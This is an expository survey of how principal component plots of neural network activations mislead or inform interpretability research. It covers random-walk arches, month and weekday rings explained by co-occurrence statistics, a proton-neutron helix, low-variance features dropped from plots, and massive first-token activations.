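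The arch has two ends, so it can't explain a ring on which Sunday lies next to Monday. If the seven days of the week formed an open sequence with the geometry of a random walk, the first two components would place Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of the arch, 3.5 to 5 times as far apart as any other two neighbouring days. For the days to form a ring, their similarity has to wrap around, so that Sunday is about as similar to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday.

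Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the exactly circulant version of their step matrix describes a closed walk, which returns to its starting point. Its waves are harmonics, which complete a whole number of cycles over the walk. They come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with equal variance, and plotting the lowest-frequency pair against each other gives a circle. The table compares open and closed walks that are long and have many dimensions, using the eigenvalue formula with half-cycles for the open walk and whole cycles for the closed one.

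| | Open walk | Closed walk |
|---|---|---|
| First component | Half a cycle, 61% of variance | One cycle, 30% |
| Second component | One cycle, 15% | One cycle, 30% |
| Third component | One and a half cycles, 7% | Two cycles, 8% |
| Plot of the first two | Parabola with separate ends | Circle |

A ring with its points in the right order is therefore evidence that the similarity wraps around. The ring need not be flat, though. The closed walk looks like a perfect circle in the plot, but 39% of its variance lies in directions the plot doesn't show. The wrap-around similarity may come directly from the statistics of the training text, whether or not the network uses the ring.

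The months pass this test in Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found "winter" between December and January. Their ring of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small is a weaker case. The years have no obvious reason to form a closed loop, so gradual change from first to last could by itself bend them into an arch. Researchers would need to compare the curve with that arch, including the size of the gap between its ends, before treating it as evidence of anything more.

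Rings can also come from the choice of distance measure. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, reanalysed the fossil teeth data that Jolliffe and Cadima had plotted and argued that PCA had hidden a ring. The evidence for the ring was strong only with cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. But the first two components held about 94% of the variance in Marchetti's analysis, so the points lay close to a plane. Ignoring length moves points in a plane onto a circle, so even a round blob with no hole would become a ring.

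Marchetti cites the U-shaped distribution of the cosine distances as further support, but a round blob would have that distribution too, because cosine distance depends only on the directions of the points. Similarly, activation vectors near a plane could form a ring just because a researcher scaled them all to length one. Scaling wouldn't put unordered labels into calendar order, though, so it can't by itself explain the weekday ring.

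### Paths through training and through layers

In 2016, Lorch proposed using PCA to plot a network's parameters during training. Two years later, Li and colleagues noted that most of the variance in such plots lay in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, who recount this history, showed that a random walk would give the same result and compared their theory with two real training runs.

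One run trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The other trained ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network, for 150,000 steps. Its parameters, about 25 million, were too many for PCA, so the researchers first projected them into a random space of 30,000 dimensions. Over 1,500 steps from the middle of training, ResNet's curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along the first component, as in a walk with a steady drift. The linear classifier resembled a random walk early on, but its higher components later became noise, as in a walk with a strong pull towards one point.

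The ResNet learned to classify 71.46% of the validation images correctly, but a random walk that learns nothing can produce almost the same curve as its training run. The curve therefore can't show that learning took place.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The purposeful drunkard*, describes being misled by this effect. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery were using a sampler, a procedure that makes partly random moves through a network's possible parameter settings. When they plotted its path along the top two components, they saw a strange, regular shape. They concluded that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, although it looked stable in all their large-scale measurements. Vaintrob later plotted simulated random walks and recognised the pattern. A walk in five dimensions still looked random, but a 250-point walk in 25 dimensions already looked suspicious, and a walk in 500 dimensions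 appeared to move steadily from left to right. As one commenter on the post pointed out, the 25-dimensional example shows that the effect doesn't require more dimensions than steps.

The post extends the warning to plots of how activation vectors change from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, adds its output to the vector it receives, just as each step of a random walk is added to the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so each token gives 13 points, counting the input to the first layer. If the 12 updates had equal lengths and were all perpendicular to each other, the first two principal components would explain 61% and 16% of the variance. Vaintrob has seen people interpret such curves as one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, but unrelated updates would produce both patterns.

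Another commenter proposed shuffling the data and checking whether the real eigenvalues stood out from the shuffled ones. This would be a poor null model for ordered data, because shuffling each coordinate separately also destroys the gradual change. Even a pure random walk would then appear structured.

A third commenter argued that the turning points in some of these curves can be meaningful. The commenter suggested that if training proceeds in stages, the first component tends to measure development instead of elapsed time, and the second tends to turn at the midpoint of that development. The commenter had only part of a proof and advised treating the idea with caution. A random walk has no stages, but its parabola also turns exactly halfway, so showing that something happened at a turning point requires separate evidence.

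Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had such evidence in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained 24 small transformers to predict numbers from examples in the input. The examples in each sequence followed one linear rule, plus noise. Some transformers saw only a few rules during training, some saw thousands, and one had an unlimited supply. A transformer could memorise its set of rules or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules.

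Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to the outputs of all the networks at more than 2,000 checkpoints each. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. In the plot, networks with 16 to 128 rules first curved towards the ridge solution and then turned away towards memorisation. The team warned that a turning point like this could be a Lissajous effect. They accepted the turn as real because each network's error on new rules was lowest at about the point where its second component turned. For the network with 128 rules, this error was lowest at step 14,700. They measured the error on different data from those used for the PCA.

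The comparison between networks also supports their reading. Networks with very few rules went straight to memorisation, and those with very many went straight to ridge regression and stayed there. If the bend came only from gradual change, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend on the number of rules. But its exact shape depended partly on the researchers' choice of checkpoints. The curves looked fairly different with only evenly spaced checkpoints, without the extra ones concentrated early in training.

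### A helix for protons and neutrons

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, argued that phantom oscillations could not explain their plots. They trained networks on data about 3,363 atomic nuclei. Given the numbers of protons and neutrons, a network had to predict properties such as the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. The networks learned a vector for each possible number. These vectors formed a helix along the first three principal components, with the numbers in order.

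The team first argued that the leading components matter to the predictions. When they kept only a few components and set the rest to zero, the network retained most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that those directions carry useful information, but it doesn't rule out a phantom pattern. Phantom oscillations also lie along the directions with the most variance, so keeping those directions preserves most of the data. People can still misread the shape even when every direction in the plot is important.

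In a phantom pattern, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. Kitouni and colleagues' second argument was that their components had richer structure than this, including periodicity and a split between even and odd numbers. They compared the patterns by inspecting plots, but the random-walk formula allows a more exact check.

The order along the first component doesn't support their claim, because PCA on a random walk also puts every point in order along its first component, which is the slowest wave. The order also has a physical cause, since binding energy generally rises with the number of particles.

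The helix is also ambiguous on its own. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) shows that a path in a high-dimensional space can look loopy and spiral when PCA reduces it to three dimensions. According to the formula, the second and third components of a random walk trace a single loop while the first moves from one end to the other. A helix with several even turns would be harder to explain this way, because it needs two components with the same frequency. But Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, so the fit doesn't measure how well a helix describes the rest.

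The split between even and odd numbers, which appears along the third component of the proton vectors, is much stronger evidence. Gradual change leaves very little variance for a property that alternates at every step, because that is the fastest wave a sequence can contain. In a random walk with 118 positions, one for each proton number, the fastest wave would explain about 0.01% of the variance, while the third component would explain about 7%. The split also has a physical explanation, because protons tend to form pairs, as neutrons do, and many properties of a nucleus depend on whether its proton and neutron numbers are even. Networks with a clearer split also made better predictions for nuclei that they hadn't seen in training.

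Comparing networks trained on different tasks also gives some support to the helix. Kitouni and colleagues found the helix only when the network had to predict binding energy, but they found some degree of ordering for many of the properties. If ordering alone were enough to produce the helix, it should have appeared for more of them.

They also changed the dimensions of the fitted helix. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. These interventions show that the network's output depends on position along the plotted directions, but they are weaker evidence for the helix in particular, because stretching another curve along the same directions could change the predictions in similar ways.

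## Circles that follow from the statistics of language

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the wrap-around similarity of the months to how often their names appear near each other in text. They proved that if this frequency depends only on the interval between two months, a simple language model will place the months on circles. The ring is then a real property of the data, and PCA displays it correctly. But the ring can appear in models that do no calendar arithmetic, and a flat plot shows only two dimensions of a curve that can extend through 11.

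### From word counts to a circle

The proof concerns word embeddings, which are models such as word2vec that give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. They learn only from which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together in a short window of text. The theory uses a matrix M with the entries

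Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

An entry of M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if three times as often. Karkada and others had already shown that training brings the embeddings close to the leading eigenvectors of M. A word's coordinate for each eigenvector is the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. If there are enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals their entry in M. The arrangement of the months therefore depends only on the 12-by-12 block of M for their names.

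Suppose each entry in that block depends only on the interval d between the two months, and call it C(d). January and February then have the same entry as November and December, or December and January. This makes the block circulant, like the matrix for a closed walk, so its eigenvectors are waves:

Σⱼ C(j − i) cos(2πnj/12) = λₙ cos(2πni/12), with λₙ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

Both sums run over all twelve months or intervals. Each harmonic from the first to the fifth again has a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue. In their plane, month m lies at

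√(λₙ/6) · (cos(2πnm/12), sin(2πnm/12)).

The first harmonic places the months around a circle in calendar order. The second goes around twice, which puts January and July at the same point. The sixth alternates between two values and needs only one component.

This result holds for any C that gives no negative eigenvalues, but it doesn't determine which harmonic is largest. For months, C falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, so the slowest harmonic is largest.

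*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and applied it to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The leading plane showed the circle of fifths, on which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart, instead of a circle in keyboard order. The order around a circle therefore reflects which items occur together, and it may differ from the order a researcher expects.

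### Sequences with two ends

Historical years don't wrap around, so Karkada and colleagues derived a separate result for them. They spread the years evenly from x = −1 to x = 1 and assumed that C = exp(−|Δx|/σ), where σ sets how slowly similarity fades. The components then alternate between sine and cosine waves, sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x) and so on, after centring and scaling. The frequencies satisfy

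tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k / [1 + σ(1 + σ)k²] for the cosines,

and the variance along component n is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²kₙ²).

At σ = 1, the first component completes about 0.65 cycles and explains 45% of the variance, while the second completes about 1.05 cycles and explains 20%. As σ grows, they approach the two waves that form the parabola of a random walk. Text statistics can therefore produce both a circle for months and an open arch for years.

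### Comparing the predictions with real models

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia directly from M instead of training word2vec. The comparison therefore tests whether real text has the assumed symmetry, but not whether training finds the eigenvectors.

The curves for months, the 365 dates of the year and the years 1700 to 2020 closely resembled the predictions. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well but usually missed their absolute size. The team attributes this to about half of M's eigenvalues being negative, which the simplest version of the theory rules out. The curve for the years also had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them that the symmetry partly breaks down.

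The team left out "May" when computing the principal components of the word embeddings because it is usually a verb. Storan and colleagues instead tried to keep only its uses as a month, about 16% of its occurrences in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They measured the fit with the cosine between each month's predicted and actual position in the first four components. The average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. They rotated each plane to fit the data, so even shuffled labels scored well above zero.

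Karkada and colleagues also recorded activation vectors from a large language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, but with the full sentence it moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. The theory can't explain this, because it gives each word a single vector. The years also departed from the prediction in that those with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar vectors, because Gemma splits years into digits.

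The evidence from geography is weaker. The team compared representations of the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings, Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a passage of text into one vector. In all three, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as they would if similarity between states decreased with distance. However, the team chose the theory's two parameters by eye and did not report a measure of how well the maps matched. They also left out Gemma's first component, which distinguished states whose names take two tokens.

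### Removing the pairs of months

The months still form a circle in the correct order without direct evidence that they occur together. To test this, the team set every entry in the matrix for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that occur together only by chance, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The paper describes this test as removing all sentences that contain two months, but the experiment edited the matrix instead.

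The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues modelled this by giving each seasonal word i a peak time tᵢ and assuming that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

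where K depends only on the time between the two peaks. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the edit hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps these shared patterns and can't reproduce every individual entry.

The team tested this explanation with small matrices of the twelve months and a few other words. Adding ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The team had picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, which made success more likely. Adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

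The experiment also shows that a null model for a circle is hard to build. A researcher who deleted every pair of months from the training text and still found a circle might conclude that the model had derived the order of the months by itself, even though the seasonal words could have produced the circle.

### The variance outside the circle

A flat plot of the months shows the first harmonic and discards the rest. The exponential formula gives the size of what is missing. If the points fill the cycle densely, the variance of harmonic n is proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²). Dividing the first term by the sum of all of them gives its share:

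2 / [(1 + π²σ²)((1/σ) coth(1/σ) − 1)].

At σ = 1, the first harmonic accounts for 59% of the variance, so 41% lies outside the plane of the circle. The full cycle has length 2 in the theory, so σ = 1 is half the cycle, or six months. The table lists the first harmonic's share for different values of σ, and also for exactly twelve points.

| σ | In months | First harmonic | Second harmonic | First harmonic, twelve points |
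|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 36% | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 54% | 17% | 56% |
| 1 | 6 | 59% | 16% | 61% |
| 2 | 12 | 60% | 15% | 62% |
| Very large | – | 61% | 15% | 63% |

Under this formula, no value of σ puts more than 63% of the variance of the twelve months into the circle.

Measured eigenvalues suggest a smaller share. In the Wikipedia sample, Storan and colleagues measured 2.17 and 1.59 for the first harmonic and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. With perfect symmetry, the two values in each pair would be equal. The first pair is 2.3 times as large as the second, compared with 3.5 times for twelve points at σ = 1. A ratio of 2.3 corresponds to a σ of about 0.3, or just under two months, and a first-harmonic share of about 49%. This estimate is rough because the entry for a month with itself doesn't follow the exponential curve, and changing that entry shifts every eigenvalue. Based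 on the four measured values alone, the first harmonic can account for at most 70% of the variance.

The loss is largest for months that are close together. For twelve points at σ = 1, the plotted distance between opposite months, such as January and July, is 90% of their distance in the full space, but for neighbouring months it is only 41%. The flat plot represents the seasons fairly well but makes neighbouring months look much more alike than they are.

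Three-dimensional plots already show some of the structure that two-dimensional plots leave out. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the month and weekday rings that Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral 7B, after scaling the vectors to length one. The points formed a ring when viewed from above, but a side view showed the ring rising and falling along the third component. In the theory, this rise and fall is part of the second harmonic.

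A sphere can hide higher harmonics in the same way. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found that the sphere was only the lowest-frequency part of the structure. In Mistral Large 2, the next components matched the second set of spherical harmonics (the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere), followed by the third set. Five of the seven models had this order.

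Their evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. From 24 astronomy books, they kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together in the text, using a one-sided threshold of p < 0.05. About one book would be expected to pass by chance. Selecting books this way makes a sky-like arrangement more likely to appear, so the result shows that some astronomy books contain the pattern, but not that they generally do.

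### Distance in a concept and distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues start with the concept instead of the text. Their subject is the representation manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a model lays out an ordered concept. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d². For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two representations is then

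2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

A small step in the concept therefore corresponds to a proportional step along the curve, however much the curve bends. Adding up these steps gives the distance between distant values. For dates in an OpenAI text embedding model, the estimated length along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the time between the dates.

This assumption conflicts with the exponential formula of Karkada and colleagues. Under that formula, the squared distance between two nearby points is proportional to d, not d². As the points become denser, the full curve develops ever finer wiggles and its length grows without limit, so the length can't measure distance in the concept.

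Both accounts can still describe a plotted curve, because a few harmonics always add up to a smooth curve. Modell and colleagues had to project the text embeddings onto a few leading components before lengths along the curve matched distances in time or colour. They noticed clear structure in the components they dropped, and suggested that the model represents similarity in a richer way than these simple distances capture. Higher harmonics could also explain this structure.

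The two papers also disagree about years. If similarity depends only on the interval, 1900 and 1901 should be as far apart as 1998 and 1999. Modell and colleagues found that recent years were further apart in GPT-2 small. A scale based on log(2019 − year) fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. The team tried this scale after equal spacing had failed, and chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. They also used vectors that an SAE had reconstructed, which might have distorted the spacing. Even so, equal spacing clearly describes these vectors poorly.

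The extra dimensions may also be useful. On a plain circle, any linear readout is a single wave around the year, so one that peaks at June responds 87% as strongly to May and July. Higher harmonics allow a linear readout to single out June. Modell and colleagues suggest that the curves in models bend through extra dimensions because this makes more functions available to later layers. But word embeddings have the same harmonics without any later layers, so usefulness can't be the only explanation.

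### Circles that disappear when there is room

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also trace the month circle to words that occur together, but in their account it depends on compression. They recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to squeeze that list into m numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds word i as

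ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum in the middle is interference. Accounts of superposition usually treat interference as noise, but here it can help. If "December" is present, "Christmas" probably is too, so overlapping directions make the reconstruction more accurate. With m = 1,000, the directions for the months formed a circle.

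As the number of dimensions, m, grew, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle vanished. Roman numerals kept their order up to larger values of m. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when m was below 6. With 6 to 10 dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

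This contradicts what Karkada and colleagues predict for word embeddings, where the circle remains even with unlimited dimensions. The results differ because the models are trained on different tasks. Word embeddings are trained to match M, so related words must overlap however many dimensions there are. The network of Prieto and colleagues is trained to reconstruct each word, which it does best without overlap when it has enough dimensions. Predicting the next token is a different task from both, so neither result shows what happens to the circle as language models get wider.

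### Circles in the data and circles in use

Some maps and circles can't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one city to another among the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, because coordinates make the task easy. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the team kept just the directions in the network's representations that encoded the coordinates, but fell to 22% when they removed those directions. Networks trained on modular addition form circles for a similar reason.

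The team therefore suggests checking whether an arrangement matches co-occurrence in the data. This check works in small networks, where researchers control the data. It can't settle the question for the arrangement of months in a large language model, because the training text contains both the seasonal statistics and questions about dates.

A periodic pattern may also be unusable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several networks on the same text and examined their vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. The vectors from a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, both had a strong pattern that repeated every ten numbers. A linear classifier could usually read the last digit from the transformer's vectors but did no better than chance on the LSTM's, even though their pattern was stronger. Other differences between the LSTM's vectors masked it.

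Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared. The transformer still learned the wave, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Co-occurrence is therefore not the only source of periodic patterns.

A circle can be readable in a model's activations without playing any part in a calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but doesn't rotate around it to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. A plot of the month circle at the token "August" would not show this.

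The answer's own geometry may matter at a later stage. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) used prompts in which a model had to continue a pattern of intervals between months. The paper reports that the part of the activations that depends on all three given months becomes organised by the answer at layer 18 and affects the output in later layers.

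## Features that a variance ranking leaves out of the plot

A network can depend on a feature that doesn't appear in a plot of its leading principal components. PCA ranks directions by variance, but a feature's importance depends on how later layers use it. In small networks trained to compute several features, the harder ones to compute usually vary less, so they tend to be missing from the plot. In large language models, a few very large activation values can account for most of the variance while carrying little information about the text.

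### Ten large features and one small one

Suppose a network stores eleven yes-or-no features along eleven perpendicular directions. Each feature is "yes" for half of the inputs, independently of the others. Ten of the features set the activation vector's coordinate along their direction to +3 or −3, and the eleventh sets it to +1 or −1.

The variance is 9 along each of the ten large directions and 1 along the small one, which makes 91 in total. The first ten principal components therefore cover the ten large features, and the small feature appears only in the eleventh. A researcher who kept ten components would retain 98.9% of the variance and lose the small feature completely.

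The next layer may still use all eleven equally. If it multiplies the large values by 1/3 and the small one by 1, each feature shifts the result up or down by 1. PCA can't detect this because it uses only the activations, not the weights that later layers apply to them. Tripling a feature's values and dividing its weight by three would leave the network's output unchanged but multiply the feature's variance by nine.

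A two-dimensional plot would show even the large features poorly. Their variances are equal, so chance imbalances in the sample determine which mixture of them becomes the first component. A mixture of ten such features roughly follows a bell curve, so the plot would probably show a blob.

Size still matters, though. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects every direction, the small feature will have the wrong sign about 2.3% of the time, and a large one about one time in a billion. Training may therefore enlarge a feature when errors in it would greatly increase the loss, in which case variance would be a rough guide to importance.

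### An easy and a hard feature in one network

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features that were equally important to the task. Their simplest network, which their later paper *Representation biases* also describes, had four hidden layers and two outputs. One output had the easy task of copying an input, and the other had the hard task of reporting whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

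The team measured a feature's share of the variance by using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, then calculating how much of the variance the predictions explained. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one, and ended up about ten times as large as the hard feature's share.

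Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the team trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs. Some of the hard feature's "missing" variance therefore belongs to its computation but is spread over more directions, which makes it even less likely to show up in a two-dimensional plot.

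The first two principal components both separated the inputs by the easy feature, although one would have been enough. The hard feature appeared in the third. When the team trained networks on two, three and four easy features, the hard one moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. Plots made with t-SNE showed it more clearly than the leading components did, but with four easy features it would have been difficult to spot even there without labels. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a realistic network with hundreds or thousands of features, any typical plot would miss some important complex ones. They are extrapolating from networks with at most five features, but the arithmetic of the worked example leads to a similar conclusion.

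The team also checked that the network used both features. For each one, they subtracted the activations predicted for "no" from those predicted for "yes", then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature for every test input without changing its answer about the other, unless they shifted the activations extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift than flipping the answer about the other. The same is true in the worked example, where flipping the small feature takes a shift of 2 and flipping a large one takes a shift of 6.

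The team also compared features present in 50% and 10% of the examples, and the rarer features took up less variance. This result is partly arithmetic, because a feature with two values a distance g apart has a variance of p(1 − p)g², where p is the fraction of examples in which it is present. At the same distance, the rarer feature has 36% of the more common one's variance. A mechanism that handles rare cases can therefore be missing from a plot just because the sample contains few of them.

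Easy features usually take up more variance than hard ones, but not always. The team trained two kinds of image-recognition network to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and took up the most variance in the plainer networks, but shape took up the most in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. When the team added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the answers to two categories, colour and texture overtook shape in the ResNets as well. In some training settings with dropout, which randomly switches off units, the hard feature also took up slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training. Researchers therefore can't correct a plot by assuming that easy features get a fixed amount of extra variance.

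Even so, these experiments suggest one reason why detection rates might differ between kinds of mechanism, as limited search requires. A plot is more likely to show features that are easy to compute, common in the data and learned early. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect across the field, which is worse if the strongest signals are also the simplest to interpret. Something similar happened with weekday arithmetic in Mistral 7B, a large language model, where the circle of answers was visible among the leading components only after Engels and colleagues subtracted other information.

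Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because their training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. In the worked example, leaving out a large feature adds 9 to the average squared error, while leaving out the small one adds only 1. An SAE with limited capacity would therefore have the lowest error if it dropped the small feature, and a search that starts from SAE directions, like the one that found the weekday circle, would then miss it.

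### Simplified models on harder tests

If the discarded components contain features that matter only in unusual cases, a simplified model should work well on familiar data and fail on harder data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in small transformers.

They first trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the type of each closing bracket, which requires finding the matching opening bracket. The second layer does this with an attention head, which compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token to determine how much that earlier token contributes to the current one.

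The team collected key and query vectors from 1,000 training sequences and plotted them along their leading directions, using a method closely related to PCA. The plots suggested a sensible algorithm in which a vector's direction encoded how deeply its bracket was nested, so each query would match keys at the same depth. The team then built a simplified model that kept only the first few directions of these vectors, and compared its predictions with the original model's.

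The simplified model with four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight dimensions did worse than the original at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster produced similar gaps.

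On new patterns, the simplified models often attended to a bracket that came too early but was an even number of positions away from the right one. They had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the precision needed to tell one depth from another, which the plots had also left out. The plotted structure was real and the proposed algorithm was roughly right, but the leading directions weren't enough to implement it in harder cases.

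Low variance may not be the only reason. Friedman and colleagues chose the directions using training sequences, so a direction that varies only at greater depths would have had almost no variance in that sample. They acknowledge that including harder examples might reduce the gap. However, they also found the opposite error when they made the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket, a simplification that doesn't depend on variance. That simplified model did slightly better than the original on the deeper sequences.

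The team repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only the predictions that the original model got right. The simplified and original models consistently agreed less on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which weren't in the training data, than on new Java code. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeated names. Simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

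Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were small, and nobody knows how large these gaps would be in a modern language model.

### Vectors a thousand times longer than the rest

In a large language model, the leading component may describe a single token. In many models, the first token of a text has a massive activation, meaning a few values so large that its vector is 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as usual. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one such vector makes a set of activations look almost one-dimensional.

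Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first vector's direction. The squares of all the points' positions along that direction add up to M + αR, out of a total of M + R. The leading direction must do at least as well, so its share is at least

(M + αR)/(M + R).

If a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while each of the others has length 1, the first vector's squared length is 1,000,000 and the squared lengths of the others sum to 999. The leading direction then accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length, whatever the other 999 tokens contain.

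Unlike PCA, this calculation doesn't centre the points, but centring hardly helps. If one token in 100 has a vector of length 1,000, the rest have vectors of length 1, and the long vectors all point the same way, the variance along their shared direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, compared with at most 1 for everything else.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the part of the first layer's output that inflates the first token. Their measure of how evenly the activations spread over directions then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention heads stopped concentrating on the first token. The long vector therefore affects how the model works. But *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the vector becomes nearly identical from one text to the next, so a component that follows it can't carry much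 information about what a text means.

A single distant point in a scatterplot is easy to notice, and researchers can leave out the first token before running PCA. Leaving out only that token may not be enough, because *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds extreme values on other tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

The effect on component counts can be large. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted how many components it took to explain 90% of the variance in the middle layers of several models. It also trained small classifiers to read a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, from activations about halfway through each model.

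| Model | Dimensions | Components for 90% of variance | Accuracy on grammatical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 95.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 794 | 97.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 2,279 | 97.0% |

By component count, the first three models look one-dimensional and the last two look extremely complex, yet the classifiers did about equally well on all five. A single number per word is unlikely to distinguish eight grammatical forms this well, so in the first three models, most of the information is probably in the remaining 10% of the variance. The classifier results show that the information is present but don't establish that the models use it.

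Such extreme dominance isn't universal. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance of individual entries of the activation vectors across a sample of 2,048 tokens. The highest-variance entry accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five together accounted for about 19%. Researchers therefore need to check for outliers in the model, layer and set of tokens they plot.

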